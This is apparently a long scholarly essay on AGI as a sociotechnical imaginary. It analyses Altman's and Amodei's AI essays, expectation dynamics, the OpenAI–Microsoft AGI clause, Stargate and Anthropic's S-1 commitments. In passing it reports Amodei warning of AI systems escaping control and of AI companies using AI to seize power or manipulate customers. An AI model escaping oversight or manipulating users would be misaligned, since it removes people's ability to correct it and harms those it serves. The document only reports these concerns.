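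A scholar could get almost any answer to whether AGI fits the definition by choosing which collective to study. The vision is nearly universal among Anthropic's employees but a minority view among American adults, and a survey of some other group would give a third result. The claim that "AGI is a sociotechnical imaginary" therefore means little unless the scholar specifies which group holds the vision.

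### Which parts of the definition AGI meets

Among the people who build advanced AI, AGI meets most of the definition. They hold the vision collectively, perform it in public and expect to achieve it through science and technology. They also want a future in which AGI has arrived safely, and their fear of the alternative does not count against that. The vision is firmly established in the institutions they run, although the companies are too young to show that it will last. AGI fits the definition least well on the shared understanding of social order. The builders agree roughly on what kind of machine they want to build, but much less on who should control it, what work people would still do or whether the machine should be able to refuse an order.

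AGI does not yet qualify as a sociotechnical imaginary for the United States as a whole. In August 2026, only about a third of adults expected even a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and people's hopes for AI come with serious doubts about whether they want the society that might result. "Vanguard vision" is the more accurate label at the national level, provided it doesn't suggest that the vanguard is poor or powerless. A government could change this verdict by writing the goal of AGI into its laws and budgets, even if few people changed their minds. The result might resemble the Swedish case, where a vision is settled in policy but has little hold on the public.

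## How company leaders present the AGI future

The heads of AI companies give some of the most widely read performances of the AGI vision. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published an essay about the world that AI could bring. In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compares the two essays and argues that they work in the same way despite their different styles, and that this similarity comes more from the companies' position than from the men's personalities.

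Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) on his personal website on September 23. VentureBeat reported that he expected AI to help people fix the climate and establish a space colony. He also thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days", although The Decoder, in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, noted that he allowed that it could take longer.

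Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and is at least ten times as long. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers because he finds "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He thinks that if everything goes right, medicine could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and poor countries could begin to catch up with rich ones.

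Barkett chose these two essays because they belong to the same genre and came out within weeks of each other, from rival companies with different cultures and attitudes to risk. A shareholder letter and a congressional testimony would differ simply because of their genres. He uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines how a writer's words, framing and omissions build a picture of society, and how that picture relates to the writer's institution. He reads each essay separately, then looks for what they share despite their different styles.

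### The four operations

Barkett finds four "rhetorical operations" in both essays. The first is self-exemption, in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei opens by explaining why he usually talks about risks instead of benefits. One reason is that he dislikes AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the end of most cancer. Barkett thinks the genre requires a utopia whatever the author's misgivings, and that the show of self-awareness makes the utopia more believable. He doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith. Barkett's example from Altman is the admission that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story".

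Barkett uses the term "teleological naturalization" for presenting the result of particular business decisions as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett observes that a path exists before anyone walks it. He also dwells on Altman's sentence "deep learning worked", which leaves out everyone who invested in it. Amodei offers a moral version, arguing that ordinary intuitions about fairness eventually lead to democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI can speed up the process.

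In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem but makes it part of an optimistic story. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and he compares today's workers to lamplighters who could not have imagined modern prosperity. Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and a shortage of good data, but still says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

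The last operation, "implicit indispensability", presents the company as necessary to the future but not as a business. Barkett finds no mention of revenue, investors or competitors in either essay, and he notes a "we" that can mean humanity or the company. Altman writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and make it into chips that run AI. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real." Both also describe suffering that AI could relieve, so critics who want slower development seem to have to justify the delay to the sick and the poor.

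### Position or personality

Barkett finds it striking that Altman and Amodei offer the public such similar futures, because as competitors they have an incentive to offer different ones. He accepts that imitation may explain part of the similarity, and that rivals in a young industry can all gain when the public believes in the same future. But he doubts that these explanations are complete, because the two leaders present their visions in such different styles. He thinks companies with enormous commercial stakes, little regulation and a suspicious public are drawn to a story that makes their authority look natural.

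He limits the claim to companies at the technical frontier that emphasize safety, address policymakers and say the stakes are civilizational. The last condition makes the finding partly circular, because companies that meet it will naturally make claims about civilization in their essays.

The study also has no negative case, meaning a company in a different position whose leader writes differently. Barkett replies that no other company occupies quite the same position, which he thinks makes the narrow claim easier to defend, but this also makes the claim harder to test. He recommends studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and it would be just as useful to study people who don't run a company. Barkett cites the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who found a similar rhetoric of transcendence, the "digital sublime", in earlier talk about computers, spread by journalists, marketers and popular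 culture. If people in such different positions used this rhetoric, being in the position of a frontier AI company can't be necessary for it, though it may strengthen the temptation.

The two essays are also not independent. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Altman's essay came out first. A shared professional culture could have produced much of the rhetoric the essays have in common, even without any pressure from the companies' current position.

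### From states to companies

The 2015 definition already covers companies, but Barkett thinks applying it to them needs justification. A company's authority rests on technical capacity and capital, whereas a state has territory, coercive power and, in his account, democratic legitimacy. He argues that an essay addressed to humanity can serve the same function as a government's science policy addressed to its citizens, since each sets the terms on which people imagine a future and names an institution to look after it. He worries that a company, unlike a government, does this without having to answer to the public.

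Barkett's contrast between AI companies and states is too simple, and it works best when the states are functioning democracies. States can impose a future undemocratically. South Korea's nuclear vision, for example, took hold under Park Chung Hee, whom voters had little means of holding to account. Companies also answer to courts and regulators to some extent.

Barkett's argument that company essays serve the same function as state policy also depends on how the essays affected their readers, which he hasn't measured. He acknowledges this, calling the essays attempts to project an imaginary and saying that only evidence about their reception could show whether the attempts succeeded.

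OpenAI adopted "the Intelligence Age", a phrase from a personal essay by Altman, in its corporate messaging. *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains the company's first television advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl, as marking the global start of that age. This use of Altman's phrase is a modest form of institutional backing.

Readers outside the company have been less accepting. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read a later Altman essay, but compares many of his statements to "hustles" and "pitches". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the safety writer thezvi thanked Altman for the same essay, then attacked it for reassuring people when, in his view, things will go badly by default. One would expect this response to a vanguard vision, and it is hard to reconcile with Barkett's stronger suggestion that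 such essays make other futures difficult to imagine.

### What would count against the thesis

Barkett reads Amodei's caveats as strengthening the vision. He distinguishes them from a careful writer's ordinary hedging, which limits particular claims. In his view, Amodei uses the preface to disarm a whole category of criticism and then does what the critics complain of. Barkett proposes that a real caveat should narrow the claims that follow it, introduce alternatives, or still matter later in the essay, and he concludes that the preface does none of these.

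The test is a good one, and the thesis needs it. Without it, leaders would count as prophets even if they expressed many doubts, because those doubts could be dismissed as cover. But Barkett applies the test mainly to the preface of Amodei's essay, and Amodei passes it several times in the body.

Barkett's quotation from Amodei's passage on biology leaves out limits that narrow Amodei's claim. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold, and asks why not a hundredfold. Barkett quotes the question, the answer "Perhaps it is possible" and, after an ellipsis, the remark about 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. The ellipsis removes Amodei's reason for caution, which is that experiments take time and often have to follow one another. Barkett also stops before the end of the sentence, where Amodei says he is very skeptical that a century of progress could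 fit into one year. Barkett gives the range of Amodei's guesses as 10 to 1,000 times the normal speed, but the 1,000-year remark implies a speed-up of 100 to 200 times.

Amodei is also less confident about democracy than Barkett suggests. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", fears that it will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and considers the victory of democracy "perhaps not even likely". Barkett emphasizes the phrase "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they gained when the Soviet Union collapsed, and takes it to mean that AI makes the triumph of liberal democracy permanent. For Amodei, this world is the optimistic result of a strategy he expects to be very difficult. He also calls rapid growth in Africa a "dream scenario", and near the end he admits he doesn't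 know whether the world he has described is realistic.

Other lines by Amodei support Barkett's argument better than some that Barkett relies on. Amodei writes in his preface that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". Near the end he grants that his vision embodies political choices that not everyone will share, but he immediately naturalizes it by adding that there is "something blindingly obvious" about it, as if most attempts to imagine a good world would arrive at roughly the same place.

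In discussing what he calls "the opt-out problem," Amodei worries that some people will refuse the benefits of AI, as some refuse vaccines, and that those least able to make good decisions will fall further behind. He rejects coercion and suggests improving people's understanding of science instead. Researchers who surveyed the "public understanding of science" once pictured the public in much the same way. In this part of the essay, Amodei doesn't obviously allow for people who refuse AI for good reasons.

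The study is thinner on Altman. Barkett offers one sentence as Altman's self-exemption, but in it Altman warns about risk and does not distance himself from prophets. Barkett also calls it Altman's "single concession to risk", although he later discusses Altman's concession about jobs. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported a third concession, that if computing power stays scarce, people may fight wars over AI and it may become a tool for the rich. This warning fits Barkett's idea of qualified acknowledgment very well, because Altman's remedy is more chips and energy, which his company wants anyway.

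Both essays tell the naturalizing story, but self-exemption is clear only in Amodei's, and qualified acknowledgment fits Altman's better. Implicit indispensability is harder to assess because much of the evidence for it is what the essays leave unsaid. Amodei is not completely silent, since he says that "powerful market forces" drive AI and worries about seeming to talk up his own investments. He also cites AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system from the rival Google DeepMind, as proof of what AI can do for biology.

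A text would clearly count against the thesis if its author seriously considered a slower or publicly run route to AGI, explained what evidence would lead the company to take it, and adjusted the recommendations to account for that possibility. Neither of the 2024 essays does this.

### Vision or sales pitch

A simpler explanation is that chief executives write such essays to benefit their companies. Presenting AGI as inevitable supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, the technology commentator M.G. Siegler asked in *An AI Call to Arms* whether the timing was meant to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion or to get ahead of a backlash against the round.

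Barkett accepts this reading but considers it incomplete because it takes the company's interests as given. In his view, an executive who writes about the fate of civilization is also helping to create a new kind of public figure, the authorized steward of humanity's technological future, and that figure has interests to defend only once it exists. Disclosure rules might be enough to correct the essays if they were merely a communication strategy, but not if they help to create the company's authority.

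This is plausible, but the essays can't settle it, because both explanations predict the same text. Drafts and internal correspondence would help, as would comparing what executives write when they are raising money with what they write when they aren't. A passage in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, suggests how hard the two are to separate. Amodei describes Anthropic's willingness to criticize government policy as a matter of principle, and also mentions that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it was doing so.

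### Two later essays

If the four operations come from the companies' position, they should recur in the same men's later writing. Naturalization and qualified acknowledgment both recur unchanged in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). Altman announces that "the takeoff has started" and describes technological progress as one smooth exponential curve. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will be getting richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He replaces the lamplighter with a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think that most people today have fake jobs.

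Altman does not use the other two operations. He makes no attempt to distance himself from prophecy, and he explains whom he means by "we" at one of the points where it matters most. He writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building a brain for the world, and then calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". In a shorter post that September, he was even more open about the commercial actor that Barkett found missing in 2024, describing more computing power as "the literal key to increasing revenue".

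Amodei's later essay departs from the pattern because it is mostly about danger: AI systems that escape control, biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei exempts himself as clearly as before. He rejects "doomerism" and says in a footnote that prophecies of doom are as unhelpful as prophecies of salvation, but he has already described AI as a rite of passage that will test humanity as a species. (Barkett quotes him as criticizing "quasi-religious" thinking in 2024, but that phrase comes from this essay, and the earlier one has "essentially religious terms".) Naturalization is even stronger than in 2024, since Amodei thinks the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

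Qualified acknowledgment fits Amodei's essay much less well. He still ends in hope and thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, but his concessions lead him to call for transparency laws, limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and heavier taxes on those who gain most from AI. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) therefore treated the essay as a set of policy recommendations for regulators to assess.

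Implicit indispensability hardly applies to Amodei. He names Anthropic throughout, discusses its profit margins, and counts AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. He warns that an AI company could use its products to brainwash its customers. He also argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This implies that no single company is indispensable, though it may also be a convenient belief for the head of an AI company.

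Barkett holds that other futures "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays. The most important difference in 2026 is that Amodei addresses the main alternative, stopping or substantially slowing the technology, and argues that it is untenable. He says that even if every democracy agreed to stop, authoritarian states would continue, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a ban on them. He instead proposes denying those states chips and using the few years gained to build AI more carefully. Because he argues against the alternative rather than omitting it, opponents can dispute each step of his reasoning.

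Naturalization is the only part of the pattern that clearly holds for both men across the later essays. It also has the greatest political consequences, because people who think AGI is coming regardless will argue about how to prepare for it and rarely about whether to build it.

### Making the vision contestable

Barkett wants people outside the companies to be able to challenge company leaders' predictions. He doesn't claim that the predictions are wrong or want to silence the leaders. He proposes countering naturalization with public forums that identify the points where AI development could go in different directions and treat each as a choice. To address implicit indispensability, he proposes settings where companies must appear as commercial actors, state their interests as interests, and argue on equal terms with everyone else who has a stake.

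Altman and Amodei have since done some of this voluntarily. That doesn't meet Barkett's requirement, because an executive who volunteers a commercial interest can choose when and how to mention it. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business in securities filings, which is closer to what Barkett has in mind. But those filings exist to protect investors, and the company has no comparable duty to a nurse who expects AI to change her job or a health ministry in a country that Amodei hopes to help.

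Jasanoff's 2003 idea of "technologies of humility" is meant to fill gaps of this kind. The technologies are institutional practices that bring the assumptions behind a technology into the open while people can still change them, and give those who will live with the results a part in the decision. For AGI, Barkett says, that would mean letting the people whom the essays describe as beneficiaries help decide the future they are supposed to benefit from. He insists on institutions because he thinks appeals to leaders' modesty are useless. Amodei had already been modest, and Barkett thinks this only added to Amodei's authority.

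Barkett sees a serious obstacle to public deliberation about AGI. Even the developers don't know exactly what their systems will be able to do, so nobody can lay out the trade-offs in advance. When citizens deliberate about where to store nuclear waste, by contrast, experts can tell them roughly what the options involve. Barkett takes the uncertainty about AGI as a reason to design new kinds of forum, but doesn't say who should sit on them or what powers they should have.

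A forum could still begin with claims that don't require anyone to predict what AGI will do, such as Amodei's case against slowing down. His case depends on whether governments could detect a violation, how much an authoritarian state would gain by cheating, and what its leaders would accept in return for restraint. Arms control specialists have worked on such questions for decades, so people other than AI company leaders could help assess it.

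## How the vision directs money and research

A company that signs contracts based on a promised future may have to keep pursuing that future even if its leaders come to doubt it, because its suppliers expect payment and its shareholders expect a return. Someone who only writes an essay about such a future has no obligation to deliver it.

### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described in his 1993 dissertation, *Promising Technology*, how an expectation (a statement about a future technology that affects what people do now) can become an obligation. Someone claims that a technology will be able to do something valuable, and people with money or influence notice and commit something to it. A company opens a laboratory, a ministry starts a funding program, a graduate student picks a thesis topic. Competitors take these commitments as a sign that the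 promise is serious, even if they have learned nothing new about the technology, and they join in because staying out now looks riskier. Once the promise has become a target, funders ask for progress toward it, researchers have staked their careers on it, and a manager who wants to stop has to explain why the company should fall behind.

Skeptics, rather than promoters, now have to argue their case. Participants also no longer need much faith in the technology, as long as each expects the others to continue. The usual example is Moore's law, the chip industry's expectation of steady miniaturization, which manufacturers came to use as a schedule.

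Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip also studied the rise of membrane technology in the Netherlands. Chemists and engineers had developed filters for purposes as different as desalting water and kidney dialysis, and had little reason to think of themselves as one field. Once people began to promote "membrane technology" as a single promising area, Dutch officials could fund it and researchers could present their projects as contributions to it. The term "AGI" may have had a similar effect for people with quite different machines in mind.

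Van Lente's account explains how a promise gains force but not which promises will gain it. Many attract a little attention and disappear, and scholars who study only the promises that last will find the sequence in every case. Even after a promise becomes a requirement, people can work toward it for decades without fulfilling it.

### Beliefs that change their own chances

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a stronger effect in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his best-known example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The rumor was false when it began, but the people who spread it can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

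A bank's survival can depend almost entirely on what its depositors believe, but building AGI also depends on what is physically possible and on whether engineers find a method that works. Belief in AGI can attract money for more attempts, but it can't guarantee that any of them will succeed.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, distinguished several forms of performativity, the capacity of a statement or model to change the thing it describes. His 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera* is about the mathematical models that traders use to price options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed today. In his terms, performativity is "generic" when people use a model at all and "effective" when using it affects what happens. It is "Barnesian," after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using the model makes the world more like the model, and he calls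 the opposite effect "counterperformativity."

MacKenzie found examples of the last two in the same market. When the Black–Scholes formula for option prices appeared in 1973, it fitted actual prices rather badly. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices calculated from the formula onto the exchange floor, and the fit improved. In the 1980s, many investment funds adopted "portfolio insurance," a strategy derived from the same theory, which required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling probably deepened the crash of October 1987, and option prices have departed systematically from the formula ever since.

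An investor's memo that mentions the AGI vision shows only generic performativity. If the memo leads the investor to put in more money, the vision has had an effect, and if that money brings AGI closer, the effect is Barnesian. Belief in the vision could also undermine itself if investors who all expect AGI soon pay for far more data centers than customers can use, and the resulting bankruptcies leave AI researchers short of money for a decade.

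### A small model of the feedback

A simple algebraic model shows how much a shared belief could increase its own chances of coming true. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let q be the chance that someone builds AGI by a certain date if nobody invests because of the vision. Let b be the chance that investors assign to it. Suppose that investment raises the real chance in proportion to belief, so that the chance of success is q + mb, where m is the share of belief that feeds back into success. Belief is self-consistent when it equals the chance that it helps to produce:

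b = q + mb, and therefore b = q/(1 − m).

If q = 0.1 and m = 0.5, investors who begin with a belief of 0.1 raise the chance of success to 0.15. When they notice this and update their belief to 0.15, the chance rises to 0.175. The steps get smaller, and belief settles at 0.2.

| Feedback (m) | Self-consistent belief when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |

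A negative m means that believing in an outcome makes it less likely. With m = 0.8, four fifths of the final chance comes from the belief. Investors who put the chance at 0.5 are still right, because the others do too.

The model also limits the effect of enthusiasm. Suppose that m is 0.5 and a publicity campaign convinces everyone that the chance is 0.9. Their investment raises the real chance only to 0.55, so investors who can check will lower their estimates back toward 0.2. Belief will stay at 0.9 only if they have no way to check. If q is zero, the self-consistent belief is also zero for any m below 1.

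Real feedback is unlikely to follow a straight line, because the tenth data center probably adds less than the first. A straight line also allows only one self-consistent belief, whereas Merton's bank has two, because confidence and panic can each sustain themselves. With q = 0.1, the formula gives an impossible probability, above 1, once m exceeds 0.9.

A survey of investors' opinions could not show whether their belief in AGI affects its chances. Investors who give AGI a chance of 0.5 might live in a world where q is 0.1 and m is 0.8, or in one where q is 0.5 and belief makes no difference.

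### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose terms depended on whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces it back to July 2019. At the time, OpenAI needed a great deal of capital for computing power but thought that building a product would distract it. It decided instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI.

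This meant that OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too loose to settle a dispute between them. In an unpublished 2023 agreement, they reportedly added a financial threshold. According to documents described by The Information in December 2024, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a system that made great discoveries but little money would not have counted. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

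The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so Microsoft would lose much less from a declaration than before. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define what that meant when the time came.

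In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for determining whether AGI had been reached had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again, replacing AGI with calendar dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

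The clause fits van Lente's sequence only in part. OpenAI was never required to reach AGI, because doing so would have released it from obligations. The requirements came instead from related commitments, such as the October 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It would need these to develop and sell AI whether or not anyone declared AGI. Microsoft behaved as van Lente expects rivals to. The same agreement allowed it to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, describes the company as setting out to prove that it can achieve superintelligence on its own.

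The revisions also show how the vision's vagueness, which had done little harm in essays and speeches, put billions of dollars in doubt once the vision had to work as a legal term. The companies tried a profit threshold and then a panel of experts before they removed the condition.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, Altman joined President Trump, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers. Hendrix (2025) recounts in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that Son told Trump to expect AGI during his term. Son immediately added that AGI was "not the goal," because superintelligence would come after it and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve.

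The event combined several of van Lente's early steps: a claim about the technology, the attention of a president who wanted to stay ahead of China, and a very large sum of money. The sum was only planned, but a planned sum is itself an expectation, and investors, suppliers and rival companies can respond to it long before anyone spends the money.

Son's promise was unusual because it had a deadline, the end of Trump's term in January 2029. People will then be able to judge whether Son was right, if they can agree on what he meant by AGI.

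### The commitments in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's spending commitments are firmer than the Stargate total, because the company had to disclose them to prospective shareholders. Its amended filing of November 2, 2026 put them at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Eight days later, another amendment raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

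Anthropic can't meet these obligations with its existing funds and current revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would receive $289 billion over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030. Adding the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit brings the total to about $436 billion, which is less than the commitments for the same period. The calculation leaves out new fundraising, but it also assumes that Anthropic spends nothing on salaries or anything else.

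Anthropic told investors in its original filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its leaders once predicted growth, and the company now needs that growth to pay for its computing commitments. It owes much of the money regardless of how much computing it uses, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered.

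It is less clear that the company now has to deliver AGI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the safety writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it has to deliver something close. He reads the business plan as centered on "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), by the investment research firm PitchBook, estimates that for Anthropic to be worth $965 billion, investors would have to expect revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50 to 60 percent a year from the third-quarter rate. That is a lot of growth, but the lower revenue figure is about what Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2024. An investor could accept the valuation by expecting Anthropic to reach Google's scale, without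 expecting machines that outperform people at most valuable work.

Amodei has described the commitments as cautious. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it will lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This counts against the idea that Anthropic has staked everything on the most optimistic future. But the forecasts are Anthropic's own, and an outsider might consider even its low-growth case optimistic.

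As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against other aims. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one of these as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The same filing warns prospective investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

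### Deep hype and venture capital

The first large investments in AGI came before there was much revenue to justify them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers "deep hype" as an explanation, his term for long-range promises of civilizational change that are nearly impossible to check in the present. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and often ends in disappointment when people see what it can do. Deep hype concerns an undefined future, so there is no agreed point at which believers should be disappointed. He draws on research by van Lente and colleagues, who found that expectations recover more easily from failure when a technology has many vague uses than when it has one specific use. AGI is an extreme case because it is supposed to do almost anything.

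Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty helps sustain the promise of AGI. People disagree about what AGI is, what anyone would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. They are also unsure how it would affect government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics. He thinks promoters benefit from this uncertainty, because investors should act now if AGI is near, and nobody can yet hold the promoters to account if it is still some way off.

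Venture capital suits the promise of AGI because it is speculative in at least four ways. Its investors imagine markets that do not exist yet, fund companies that have no profits, and bet on technologies that nobody has built. They also speculate ethically, by backing projects that claim to protect humanity's future and presenting themselves as its stewards. This system depends on stories about the technology, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions" because companies and researchers present something unbuilt with the authority of established science. The stories attract money, which makes them more believable. His main examples are Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology startup.

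In the model above, deep hype would be a belief that stays at 0.9 because investors can't find out that the real chance is lower. The mechanism is coherent, but Belsunces Gonçalves studies what promoters said in public, not how investors made their decisions. His evidence therefore doesn't show that investors put money in because of the grand promises they heard.

Venture investors can fund a promise they think will probably fail. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of success and that success would return thirty times the stake. The average return is three times the stake, so an investor with many such bets should take this one even though it will probably lose. A large investment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect the company to succeed.

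Part of the argument is also out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "almost entirely speculative" and says it has no clear path to profit. By 2026, companies that describe AGI or something like it as their aim had tens of billions of dollars in revenue from its predecessors. He could reply that income from a coding assistant isn't income from AGI, and he already holds that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of existing AI. But that progress also gives investors a reason to think the promise is less empty than it was.

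Some of the promises can be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg that gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. It is hard to judge a probability from one case, but the date is close enough that people will soon know whether AGI arrived by then.

### AGI as a research goal

Investment decides what many AI researchers work on. In a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argued that the goal has damaged the field, and listed six traps. One of them, the "goal lottery," is close to van Lente's concern. A goal can win because of money, circumstance or luck, largely regardless of its scientific merit.

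Three of the co-authors discussed the paper with Hendrix. The first trap the paper lists is the "illusion of consensus." Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that people who name AGI as the goal assume everyone knows what it is and agrees that it is good. Other aims then get less attention. She had worked at an assistive technology company, where the goal was to help the user and nobody needed a general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin worries that the vague word lets people skip an argument about what matters and to whom, a concern Eryk Salvaggio also had about design workshops.

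Another trap is "supercharging bad science." A scientist who tests a hypothesis states in advance what result would count against it. Exploring what might be true is also legitimate, but it can't confirm anything in the same way. Mitchell thinks people pursuing AGI tend to confuse the two. Salvaggio added that when a new model performs well, people conclude that "it works" and then reason backward to a theory of why. A scientist should also want to know whether it works for the reasons its designers predicted.

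Blili-Hamelin concedes that all the scientific problems in that part of the paper exist without AGI, and he thinks the word's vagueness only makes them worse. The argument is therefore more modest than the paper's title suggests, since a field that gave up the word might keep most of these problems. He was also surprised by how many thoughtful accounts of AGI he found.

The claim that AGI crowds out other research needs figures that the interview doesn't provide, such as the share of funding or new doctorates that went to assistive technology before and after the boom. One counterexample is DeepMind, whose founders set out to build general intelligence. It produced AlphaFold to solve a specific problem in biology, which shows that funding for a distant goal can also support useful work along the way. But AlphaFold had a clear target and an independent test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues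 want more research goals of that kind.

Their complaint about vagueness is also a problem for van Lente's mechanism, because funders would struggle to hold anyone to a commitment to AGI if nobody can say what AGI is. In practice, funders can hold companies to measurable substitutes, such as benchmark scores, release dates and sales, so a company's commitment to AGI becomes a commitment to improve those numbers.

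### Revenue as a rival explanation

The simplest alternative explanation is that investors look at what AI can do and what customers pay for it. On this view, they would have invested the money without any talk of AGI.

Anthropic's accounts strongly support this view. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the October filing, puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023, about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending on computing and infrastructure fell relative to revenue, from more than ten times revenue in 2023 to 160 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Most of the income came from businesses that paid by usage. They were buying help with coding, accounting and other current tasks, and didn't need a theory about the future to do so.

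The third quarter was more mixed. Revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier and larger than in the whole first half. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had bought expensive computing at short notice. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment.

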